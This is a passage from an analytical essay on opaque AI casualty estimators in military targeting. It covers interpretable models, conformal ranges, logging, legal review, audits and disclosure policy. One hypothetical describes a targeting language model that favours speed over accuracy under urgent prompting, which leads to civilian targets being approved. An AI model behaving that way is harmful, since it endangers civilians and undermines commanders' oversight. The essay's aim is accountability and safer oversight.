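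A purely additive model also can't account for ten phones meaning something different by day than by night. Engineers can add curves for pairs of inputs, which sometimes helps a lot. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested one such model on bicycle rentals, which resemble a head count at least in being counts of people's activity. Adding these curves cut the typical error from about 100 to 49.

Koike's main complaint is that many of these supposedly readable models have fitted curves and surfaces too jagged for an expert to compare with what is known about the subject. A model with fifty inputs can also have up to 1,225 pair terms. Koike therefore allows only 15 terms and forces each into the shape of one smooth hill or valley. On the bicycle data, this gave an error of 66, much lower than with no pair terms but clearly higher than with unrestricted ones. On Californian house prices, the error was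 over a quarter larger than with unrestricted pairs. So there is a trade-off after all, at least between accuracy and a form that somebody could check in an evening. Koike also had to train each model from ten random starting points and keep the best fit, so two staffs might get different readable models from the same data.

Interpretable models are hardest to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and an analyst would learn nothing from a separate curve for each one. Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. In a photograph of a bird, such a network can match the head or throat to a typical example of the species, and it is about as accurate as the ordinary network it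 is based on.

To estimate how many people are in a courtyard, the network might match it to a training image of a courtyard full of displaced families. The commander could compare the two images and disagree with the match. But training also determines which images the network treats as similar, and it may have matched these two because of a shadow. The commander couldn't tell that from the images alone.

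A more modest option is to have a neural network count cars and lit windows, then pass those counts to an additive model. An analyst can check a count of three cars against the image without knowing how the network found them.

### Separate figures for presence, damage and casualties

That arrangement already splits the estimate in two. A divided estimate goes further, with separate figures for the number of people present, the structural damage and the share of occupants hurt. The commander can then replace one figure and keep the others. In the earlier example, 20 people and a 29.5 per cent average chance of harm gave 5.9 casualties. If 15 more people arrived last week and the model's count leaves them out, the commander changes 20 to 35 and gets 10.3 casualties.

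Rudin argues that black boxes are hard to combine with information from outside the database. The COMPAS score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know this. A commander given only a casualty total has the same difficulty with a patrol report of new arrivals. If the model gives a separate figure for the number of people present, the commander can at least adjust that figure, provided the model hasn't already counted the new arrivals.

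A divided estimate fails when the parts depend on one another. Suppose that on half of all nights a building holds 10 people, who sleep in the inner rooms and face a 10 per cent chance of harm. On the other nights it holds 30, and because the inner rooms are full, the average chance rises to 50 per cent. A divided estimate that multiplies the averages gives

$$20 \times 0.3 = 6$$

but the true expected number is

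$$0.5 \times (10 \times 0.1) + 0.5 \times (30 \times 0.5) = 8$$

A single model might learn this connection from data, if the data existed. Separate models can account for it only if one passes the next the range of possible head counts and the conditions associated with each. This information would also let the commander distinguish a house full of people from a hall that is usually empty.

An officer who wants the strike to go ahead can lower the head count from 20 to 4 as easily as raise it to 35, so lowering it should require stronger evidence than raising it.

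### Learned forecasts and written rules

Some researchers would extend the division to the legal judgment. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, sketch a hybrid system in which learned parts make the forecasts and written rules apply the law. The learned parts list the possible attacks, predict the results of each with their probabilities, and score every result for military advantage and incidental harm. To train the scoring, people would rate a large number of possible results by hand. The rules then discard any attack that breaks a weapons treaty, misses the commander's goals or fails one of three tests taken from Article 57. The proportionality test is

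$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

where $IH$ is the expected incidental harm, $MA$ the expected military advantage and $p$ the highest ratio that somebody has decided to accept.

Kwik and colleagues designed this for a fully autonomous weapon, but they note that a decision aid might use only some of the functions, such as the damage calculation. Their position paper describes a hypothetical system, and they do not claim that anyone could build it.

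Lawyers can object to the rules because they are written down. The rule for minimising harm, for example, selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose the first attack has a harm of 6 and an advantage of 12, and the second has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 3. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.67, so the rule selects the first attack, which does three times as much harm. Kwik and colleagues want to leave room for military needs, since the law doesn't require a commander to give up most of the advantage, but a lawyer might still think a ratio is the wrong way to do that.

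Another rule covers the choice between targets of similar value. As written, it selects the first target if the advantages are similar and the first causes less harm. Otherwise it selects the second, so when the advantages differ, the choice depends only on the order in which the targets are listed. This is probably a notation error. A reader can find it in a few minutes, whereas a similar fault in a trained network might go unnoticed for years.

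The rules can give a wrong result when the scores entered into them are wrong. In the phone outage example, $p = 1$, the advantage is 4, and each casualty counts as one unit of harm. Six expected casualties give a ratio of 1.5, so the attack fails the test. The faulty estimate of 1.2 casualties gives a ratio of 0.3, so the attack passes. The commander can read the rule and the threshold, but the error is in the casualty estimate.

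Kwik and colleagues accept opaque forecasts because the law treats assessments of harm and advantage as largely qualitative and subjective. That subjectivity explains why two reasonable commanders may reach different answers, but it is a weaker reason to let a commander use a figure without knowing its basis. It also fits poorly with the 2021 paper in which two of the three asked for a reasonable understanding of how a capability will work. Kwik and colleagues do propose statistical tests for the learned parts of a system and formal and legal analysis for its rules. For casualty forecasts, the shortage of reliable data on strike outcomes limits the statistical tests.

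A system can also do without learned forecasts. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes one made entirely of defined concepts, relationships and rules. The model assesses the harm to civilians when someone attacks an enemy's AI system, for instance with malware, not the harm from strikes that an AI system plans. It therefore offers an alternative structure for estimates but doesn't replace the casualty worksheet.

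One demonstration uses an invented cyber attack on an enemy decision-support system that shares computers with civilian emergency services. If the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "Severe", a rule calls for a measure to reduce the harm, such as delaying the malware until the civilian services can be disconnected. The rule applies here because the probability is 0.81 and the severity is "Severe". Anyone reviewing the decision can trace it to those two values.

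The rule doesn't show where the 0.81 comes from. If the value were 0.74, the rule would not apply, however severe the harm. Maathuis and Cools also describe a severity scale that runs up to "catastrophic". If that is a separate level, the rule as written would not apply to a catastrophic outcome, because it matches the word "Severe". The approach is attractive because a commander can question all of this, but one invented case is no evidence that the assessments are right. Someone would have to write new concepts and rules to estimate casualties from bombs, and would still have to find the numbers to enter.

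### A range with a known success rate

The three designs so far show some of the model's reasoning. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, measures how far off the model's estimates tend to be without showing how the model reaches them.

Suppose analysts have checked the model's head counts for 99 buildings that it wasn't trained on. They sort the errors by size, ignoring whether each count was too high or too low, and the 90th smallest error is 8 people. For the next building, the model predicts 20 people, so the staff reports a range of 12 to 28.

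That range contains the true number with a probability of at least 90 per cent, if the new building is like the others. The reason is simple. Put the new building's error in line with the 99 old ones, and it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of them, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old errors. In general, with $n$ past errors and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the analyst uses the error in position

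$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. Nothing in the argument depends on how the model works, so it applies to a random forest and a huge neural network alike. A 99 per cent range would need the largest of the 99 errors, and a 99.9 per cent range would need at least 999 checked buildings.

With a casualty factor of 0.3, the range of 12 to 28 people becomes 3.6 to 8.4 casualties. The commander can now ask whether the strike would still be acceptable at 8.4 casualties, which a single estimate of six would not prompt them to ask.

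The guarantee fails when new cases differ from old ones. During the phone outage, the model predicts 4 people, and the staff reports a range of 0 to 12 while 20 people are inside. The range is no wider than it was the day before, because its width comes from the old errors. If the outage affects half the buildings and pushes all their errors above 8, the share of ranges that contain the truth is

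$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$$

and the screen still shows 90 per cent.

Even without an outage, the 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all buildings. If 90 buildings in 100 are homes and ten are assembly halls, a method that is right about every home and wrong about every hall meets the guarantee exactly. Analysts can keep a separate list of errors for halls and use it to give halls their own 90 per cent range. They would need at least nine checked halls, and with only nine, the range would extend above and below the estimate by the largest error on the list.

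The method works better for head counts than for casualties, because strike reviews miss some victims. If the model tends to underestimate casualties, these uncounted victims make its errors look smaller than they are, and the range comes out too narrow.

### Refusing to estimate

A system that detected the outage could withhold its estimate. The commander would learn that the model was trained on few such cases, and the staff would go back to the worksheet or send a drone.

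Designers can have the model withhold its estimate when new inputs lie beyond a set distance from the training cases. This may not catch the phone outage, because a large building with two active phones is not unusual at midday. The inputs still resemble the training cases, even though a low phone count no longer indicates that few people are inside. Designers can also run the phone-based network alongside the one based on floor area and cars, and issue a warning when their estimates differ widely. This catches the outage, but not an error that both models share. If neither has training examples of people sheltering in a disused factory, both may predict that it is empty.

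Any such detector will miss some faulty data and flag some sound data. Suppose a staff assesses 1,000 buildings, of which 50 have faulty phone data. The detector flags 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the other 950. The model then withholds 135 estimates, 95 of them unnecessarily, and a busy staff may start to override the detector. The model also gives estimates for the ten buildings whose faulty data the detector missed, and officers may trust those estimates more because no warning appeared.

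A plain rule is probably better than a general detector for faults that people can foresee. For example, the system could check whether the local phone network is running and, if it isn't, withhold every head count that uses phones. Such rules can't cover faults nobody thought of, and the detector that Benson and colleagues tried on satellite data isn't yet reliable enough to catch those.

A model's refusal to give an estimate must also affect whether the strike is approved. It protects nobody if the approval form treats a missing estimate as "low" or allows the strike to go ahead without one.

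### What the commander sees on the screen

An interface can show a commander how old each input to an estimate is without changing the model. Next to an estimate of 20 people, it could list ten phone signals from two minutes ago, a satellite image from 34 days ago and a census from before the war. US doctrine already requires a warning for old imagery, and this would extend that warning to every input.

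The age of the data is not enough. During the outage, the phone data are two minutes old and wrong, so an officer who looks only for stale entries would approve them. The commander has to see that the count relies on phones. A long list brings its own problem. Rudin notes that errors in entering the data become likely when a model has many inputs. With 50 inputs and a 1 per cent error rate for each,

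$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so about four estimates in ten would contain at least one wrong entry. Few officers would read 50 lines to find it. Showing the handful of inputs whose change moves the estimate most would be more practical.

The same screen could let the commander change an input and see the new estimate. Readable models can be faster at this, which is a small practical advantage. In the heart disease study, the additive model scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while one of the black boxes took more than 19 minutes. At those rates, the 20,000 reruns that Bilodeau and colleagues calculated for a thorough test of ten inputs would take a fraction of a second with the additive model and over four minutes with the black box.

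What-if changes also help staff who want a lower casualty estimate to get one. The interface should therefore separate changes to the strike, such as a different aimpoint or hour, from changes to the facts, such as the number of people inside, and prompt for a source when someone changes the facts.

The remaining proposal is to give commanders time to question an estimate. The Geneva Academy, which specialises in humanitarian law and human rights, and the ICRC held an expert consultation on AI in military decisions to use force and published a report on it in 2024. One concern raised there was how the design and speed of such systems affect the people who must make the legal judgment. The consultation collected informed opinion but did not measure whether a particular screen helps officers catch wrong estimates.

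An interface could hide the model's number until the officer has entered a guess, which should reduce anchoring. It could also lock the approval button for ten minutes. But an officer with 120 estimates to review would then spend 20 hours waiting, so the pause works only if the command also accepts fewer strikes or assigns more people.

### Which cause of opacity each design addresses

Secrecy, lack of expertise and the mismatch between a model's calculations and human concepts each need a different remedy, so no single design deals with all three.

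| Design | Secrecy | Lack of expertise | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Only if the owner releases the curves | Reduced, if the curves are smooth and few | Removed for tables, mostly not for images |
| Divided estimate | Reveals the intermediate figures | Reduced, since each figure has a plain meaning | Removed between the parts, not inside them |
| Learned forecasts with written rules | Only if the owner releases the rules | Reduced for lawyers | Removed for the legal tests, not for the forecasts |
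| Conformal range | No effect | Little effect | No effect, but gives the usual size of the error |
| Refusal to estimate | No effect | Little effect | No effect, but keeps the model out of some unfamiliar cases |
| Interface | Reveals the inputs and their age | Reduced | No effect, though reruns show how the output responds |

The designs can be combined. A divided estimate with an additive head count, a tested blast model and a check on the phone network would have dealt with most of the errors in the outage example. Companies may not want to supply one, though. Rudin observes that they have little reason to sell a model simple enough to copy, and that COMPAS would apparently be readable if its owner published it. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who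 introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A military buyer could write that requirement into a contract. If the additive head count were off by five people on average and the black box by four, the command would then know that choosing the black box would reduce the average error by one person but leave the commander unable to ask why.

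## Records, reviews and disclosure

A model that displays its inputs helps the officer who must approve a strike, but other people also have questions about the estimate. A legal adviser needs to know whether anyone has checked the model for this kind of use. After the strike, an investigator needs to know what the commander saw, legislators need to know whether the military's rules work, and the victims' families and the wider public want to know how the strike came about. Most of the records that could answer these questions have to be created before the strike.

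### A strike near al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, a strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find the targets.

An investigation by Airwars and The Independent, published in March 2026, reported the US reply that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike used AI. Before giving that reply, a spokesperson had said that a comprehensive internal investigation found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said that the command couldn't tell whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

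Both answers can be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, reports that they examine whether a strike harmed civilians, not what technology helped select the target. The second answer is also narrower than some retellings suggest. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the department called it impossible to determine whether AI was used. But the words Airwars quotes are about whether the strike matched Moore's description, so they don't prove that no record exists anywhere.

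A complete log would settle the question by listing each program that processed data about the car, with its version and output. It wouldn't show how much the officers relied on that output. Because Maven detects objects, a log of its detections also wouldn't show how many bystanders the staff expected to hurt, so the casualty estimate would need a separate entry. The table-based method leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, so the estimate for the car may well have been zero.

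### What a log has to contain

In the phone outage example, a useful entry would contain all the inputs, including the two active phones and the time of that reading, the model version, and the output of 4 people and 1.2 casualties. An investigator could then enter ten phones instead of two, get 20 people and six casualties, and see that the outage had caused the low estimate. An investigator who had only the output would know that the commander saw an estimate of 1.2 casualties, but not why it was so low. If the entry left out the version, the investigator might rerun a retrained model by mistake.

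The log also has to record any changes people make to the model's estimates. If the model estimated 20 people and an officer replaced that with 4, retraining the model won't fix the problem.

Kwik (2025) suggests in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that design standards could require AI systems to log every input with its output, much as airliners carry flight recorders. The log would take little storage for a model with 50 numerical inputs, but more for one that uses satellite images. It would preserve the evidence, but an investigator would still have to interpret a calculation that doesn't match human concepts.

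A record is also useless if the people who need it never see it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noted in 2019 that the site of the Minab school had changed. The analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Airwars reports that by 2025 the US geospatial intelligence agency produced so much material with AI that it had created a standard disclosure for it. That disclosure can get lost too, and it would help an investigator only if the staff kept it in the file on the strike.

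### Documentation for the commander

A commander has no time to read logs, so one or two pages of documentation would be more useful, provided they cover what the model estimates, what data it uses, where its training data came from and when it is known to fail. For the phone-based model, the most important line would be the warning about network outages. If the documentation gave the date of the latest data on residents, the commander could also use it to answer the earlier question about the 15 displaced people.

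The documentation should also state what the software does not check. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation of the Minab strike. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises that report, officials said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and had expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the system, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff relied on a check that Palantir didn't consider its job, and a sentence in the documentation could have corrected their expectation if they had read it.

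Documentation can only list failures that somebody has found. Kwik describes hypothetical drones that mistake civilians for targets when a regional clothing pattern appears at a particular angle. The developers had tested the drones on typical local clothing but missed this failure.

### Whether legal review covers decision aids

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Lawyers disagree about whether this applies to software that only advises the people who decide on an attack. A casualty estimator needs no review if "means and methods" covers only the things that inflict harm, but it may need one if the term also covers the way a force plans its attacks. Kwik assumes that reviews should include decision-support systems, but he doesn't try to settle the legal question.

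A state can require such a review as a matter of policy, whether or not Article 36 requires one. The review would give the legal adviser practical help, because reviewers can attach conditions to an approval. For example, if they prohibit using the head-count model while the phone network is down, the adviser can check the network minutes before a strike without understanding the model.

But few states seem to carry out these reviews even for weapons, and Kwik describes implementation as generally low. Reviewers of an estimator would also have to decide whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain the model. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* raises this question about AI in attacks generally. For casualty estimates, reviewers would have to answer it with incomplete data on past strikes.

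### Assessment after approval

Kwik's main proposal deals with faults that appear only in use. In another invented case, a language model helps officers analyse targets and does well in tests. In the field, officers under pressure word their requests urgently, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the targets the officers approved were civilian.

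Most rules for repeating a legal review would not apply here, because they depend on a change in the system or its use. The US directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, requires a new review if the algorithms, mission or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved. In Kwik's case, the model had this weakness from the start, but people discovered it only later. He therefore wants every approval to be provisional. The military would collect data on each deployment without waiting for complaints, and restrict or withdraw the approval if the data revealed a fault.

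He also wants units to share reports with one another, because a single unit may see too few strikes to recognise a pattern. Suppose a head-count model normally makes a serious underestimate in 2 per cent of strikes. A unit that carries out ten strikes has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so a single error could easily be bad luck. But if ten such units each report one, that makes ten errors in 100 strikes, when only two would be expected. The probability of seeing that many by chance is less than 1 in 10,000.

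Kwik thinks commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation until engineers find the cause. If all ten errors came from the same district, they should stop using the model there. It would be unreasonable to guess that the phones are at fault, adjust the phone count and carry on.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, welcomes responsible iteration but opposes iterating on the battlefield instead of testing beforehand. It also warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Kwik assumes that militaries have already done the normal tests and reviews, so he doesn't defend using battlefield iteration to replace them. He and Human Rights Watch still seem to disagree about systems that nobody can test fully in advance. Kwik would allow provisional use, while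 Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium until states have stronger safeguards.

For a casualty estimator, a military could avoid part of this dispute by having staff run the head-count model on real buildings, hide its estimates from commanders and compare them with observations of who was there. Engineers could then learn from the model's mistakes without those mistakes influencing a strike.

Kwik acknowledges that repeated assessment takes staff, time and money, and that tracking civilian harm after every attack may divert resources from other operations. He presents repeated assessment as best practice rather than an existing legal requirement. It also can't work if post-strike reviews rarely find the victims.

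### Access to the supplier's model, and audit

An investigator can't rerun an estimate if the military no longer has the model. The purchase contract has to give the state a saved copy of each version used in operations, a description of the training data, notice of every update and permission for outside experts to run tests. Suppliers may refuse some of these terms to protect trade secrets, or charge more for them. The state has more bargaining power before it signs the contract than after its staff depend on the product.

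The Maven Smart System, for example, included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hudson cites a Reuters report that Palantir would then have to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven. Investigators looking into an earlier strike could rerun Claude's part of the analysis only if someone had kept the version used at the time and the right to use it.

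An independent auditor with the saved model and a log could rerun 200 randomly chosen estimates and check whether the results match. The auditor could also check whether the staff followed the legal reviewer's conditions and how officers changed the numbers. If officers had changed 50 head counts and lowered 45 of them, the auditor should ask for the evidence behind each reduction. Such an audit can reveal misuse without explaining how the network works, but checking whether the head counts were right requires outside evidence.

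Nobody has to act on an audit. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing problems with the military's main target database, and The Decoder reports that the replacement is years behind schedule.

Hudson proposes a stronger rule in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would automatically suspend the AI system involved from comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. He compares this with software companies that stop releasing new versions when a service fails too often. The rule would pressure the military to investigate, because the military would want its system back. But applying it requires knowing which system was involved, and in the al-Qaim case the command said it couldn't tell.

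### What states have promised

NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes the principle of "Explainability and Traceability", under which military AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". In the legally non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the United States and other countries committed to methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own "relevant defense personnel" can inspect and audit.

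The newer texts are more general. According to Davit Khachatryan, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirms that humanitarian law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life and calls for appropriate safeguards. The Paris Declaration of February 2025 concerns human control over weapons that use AI. UN resolution 80/58 of December 2025 led to the informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch complains that the political declarations use abstract language about "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing legal duties.

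Sullivan argues in his Lieber Institute article that explainability has lost priority. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 reaffirmed the earlier principles but set no goals for explainability, and the Political Declaration doesn't mention it. He suspects that excitement over ChatGPT and the belief that more accurate models are harder to explain led militaries to develop systems first and leave explanations for later.

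The record supports Sullivan only in part. Kwik lists the United States and NATO among those with explainability requirements, and cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. So in the same year, the US government left explainability out of an international declaration but kept it in its own rules for weapons, which doesn't look like a simple loss of interest. But both the US and NATO rules are older than Sullivan's article, so they aren't evidence that explainability has regained ground since. Explainability has apparently lost priority in new commitments, though the old ones remain in force.

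Sullivan also objects that the Declaration covers the materials and methods used to build a model, but not the model itself. This matters less for casualty estimates than he suggests. Commanders would learn from honest documentation of the data sources that the model counts phones, which is the fact they need in the outage. The bigger weakness is that the Declaration promises access only to defence personnel, so it doesn't help legislators, outside investigators or the public.

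### The American position

The most relevant US policy is Directive 3000.09, which Kwik cites. It deals with autonomous weapons, so it doesn't cover software that gives a human commander a casualty estimate. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would partly close this gap. According to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1513 would make the Pentagon update its policies to include AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force.

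*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes bill language that mentions planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. The quoted list omits collateral damage estimation, but staffs do it alongside weaponeering, so the new policy would probably apply to it. The Pentagon could require logs and documentation, or it could include only a general reference to human judgement. The bill also calls for a framework to bring AI models into use quickly.

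Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October. But on 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), so section 1513 was not yet law. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts. This could help legislators find out what access the military has to its suppliers' models.

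In March 2026, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 representatives wrote to the Pentagon with questions about the Minab strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported on 24 March that the lawmakers had received no official explanation. Much of what the public later learned came from officials who talked to reporters.

Records need staff to review them, and the US programme for preventing and investigating civilian harm has shrunk. Air Force Times described cuts that left one person on Central Command's casualty assessment team. Hindustan Times reports that officials involved in the Minab investigation listed cuts in civilian-protection staff among the problems. At the same time, the Pentagon has made Maven a formal programme of record, a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use, so adoption is moving faster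 than the capacity to check the results.

### What the public could see

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, want an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and its effects on civilians. Before the moratorium ends, states would have to exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and require all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also wants common standards for testing, legal review, auditing and post-action review, and accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

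The moratorium would probably cover learned casualty estimates, because the briefing lists the assessment of expected civilian harm among the uses of greatest concern. It would therefore stop accurate models as well as poor ones. It is less clear whether the moratorium would cover an alert that only delays a strike, such as a warning that people have entered the courtyard. The demand for explainability also does not specify how much explanation is enough. Few neural networks would meet a strict standard, but if the standard were loose, a supplier could satisfy it with a heat map that misrepresents how the model reached its estimate.

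Militaries could publish their casualty estimates beside the results of their strikes. The US-led coalition against the Islamic State already publishes some results. One report from its task force, CJTF-OIR, gives the date, province and coordinates of a December 2023 strike in Iraq that the coalition found had probably killed one civilian and injured two. The entry includes no pre-strike estimate, so readers can't tell whether the staff expected three casualties or none. The same report covers the strikes of 2 February 2024 in Iraq and Syria. According to an earlier Airwars record, the coalition admitted two deaths from those strikes without specifying the country, but Airwars' 2026 article refers to one admitted casualty.

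Suppose a military published the following table for a year of strikes. All the figures are invented.

| Casualties estimated per strike | Strikes | Strikes reviewed | Total estimated in reviewed strikes | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| 1 to 5 | 80 | 40 | 100 | 130 |
| 6 or more | 20 | 20 | 180 | 150 |

Across all the reviewed strikes, the staff estimated 280 casualties and reviewers found 304. These totals are close, but the high estimates were somewhat too high, and reviewers found 24 casualties in the 60 strikes where the staff had estimated zero. If the military chose those 60 strikes at random, the 300 strikes with estimates of zero probably caused about 120 casualties in total. If it reviewed only strikes where somebody had alleged harm, the total could be as low as 24. The table is therefore hard to interpret unless the military also publishes how it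 chose the strikes to review.

### Secrecy around an opaque model

The main objection to disclosure is that it helps the enemy. If an armed group learned that a model counts two people for every active phone, it could leave 40 phones switched on in an unoccupied weapons store. The model would estimate that 80 people were there and, at a casualty factor of 0.3, predict 24 casualties. Kwik explains that this is hard to prevent because the defender can guard only against weaknesses it knows about, and an attacker needs to find only one.

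This is a good reason to keep the list of inputs from the public, but not from the commander. People who call for transparency often have different audiences in mind. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, notes that for some, transparency means that a military's own commanders understand a system well enough to intervene when it goes wrong.

Tiered access would give each group only what it needs. The commander would see the inputs and known failures, the legal adviser would see the review and its conditions, and a cleared investigator would see the full log and the saved model. Legislators with clearance could see the contracts and audit results. The public would learn whether AI contributed to a strike that harmed civilians, and would see yearly totals like those in the table. These totals would not reveal the inputs or the weapons. The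 United States has long done something similar with the table-based method. Anyone can read the 2015 instruction and its formula, but the reference tables are kept on a secret network.

Access may not be enough, as Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025). National security agencies already work largely in secret, and they now use AI systems that their own officials may not understand. People with clearance, such as government lawyers, inspectors general and members of congressional committees, are supposed to check secret decisions on the public's behalf. If they can't follow the model either, they may see every document and still be unable to judge the decision. Human Rights Watch also warns that military and classified licensing makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for systems that are already opaque.

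Deeks's argument applies most strongly to single estimates. A committee doesn't have to understand a neural network to see that strikes estimated to cause no civilian casualties caused 24. But it needs honest reviews of those strikes and the freedom to discuss them. A legislator who learns of the 24 casualties only in a classified briefing may be unable to tell anyone, which is a strong reason to publish at least the yearly totals.
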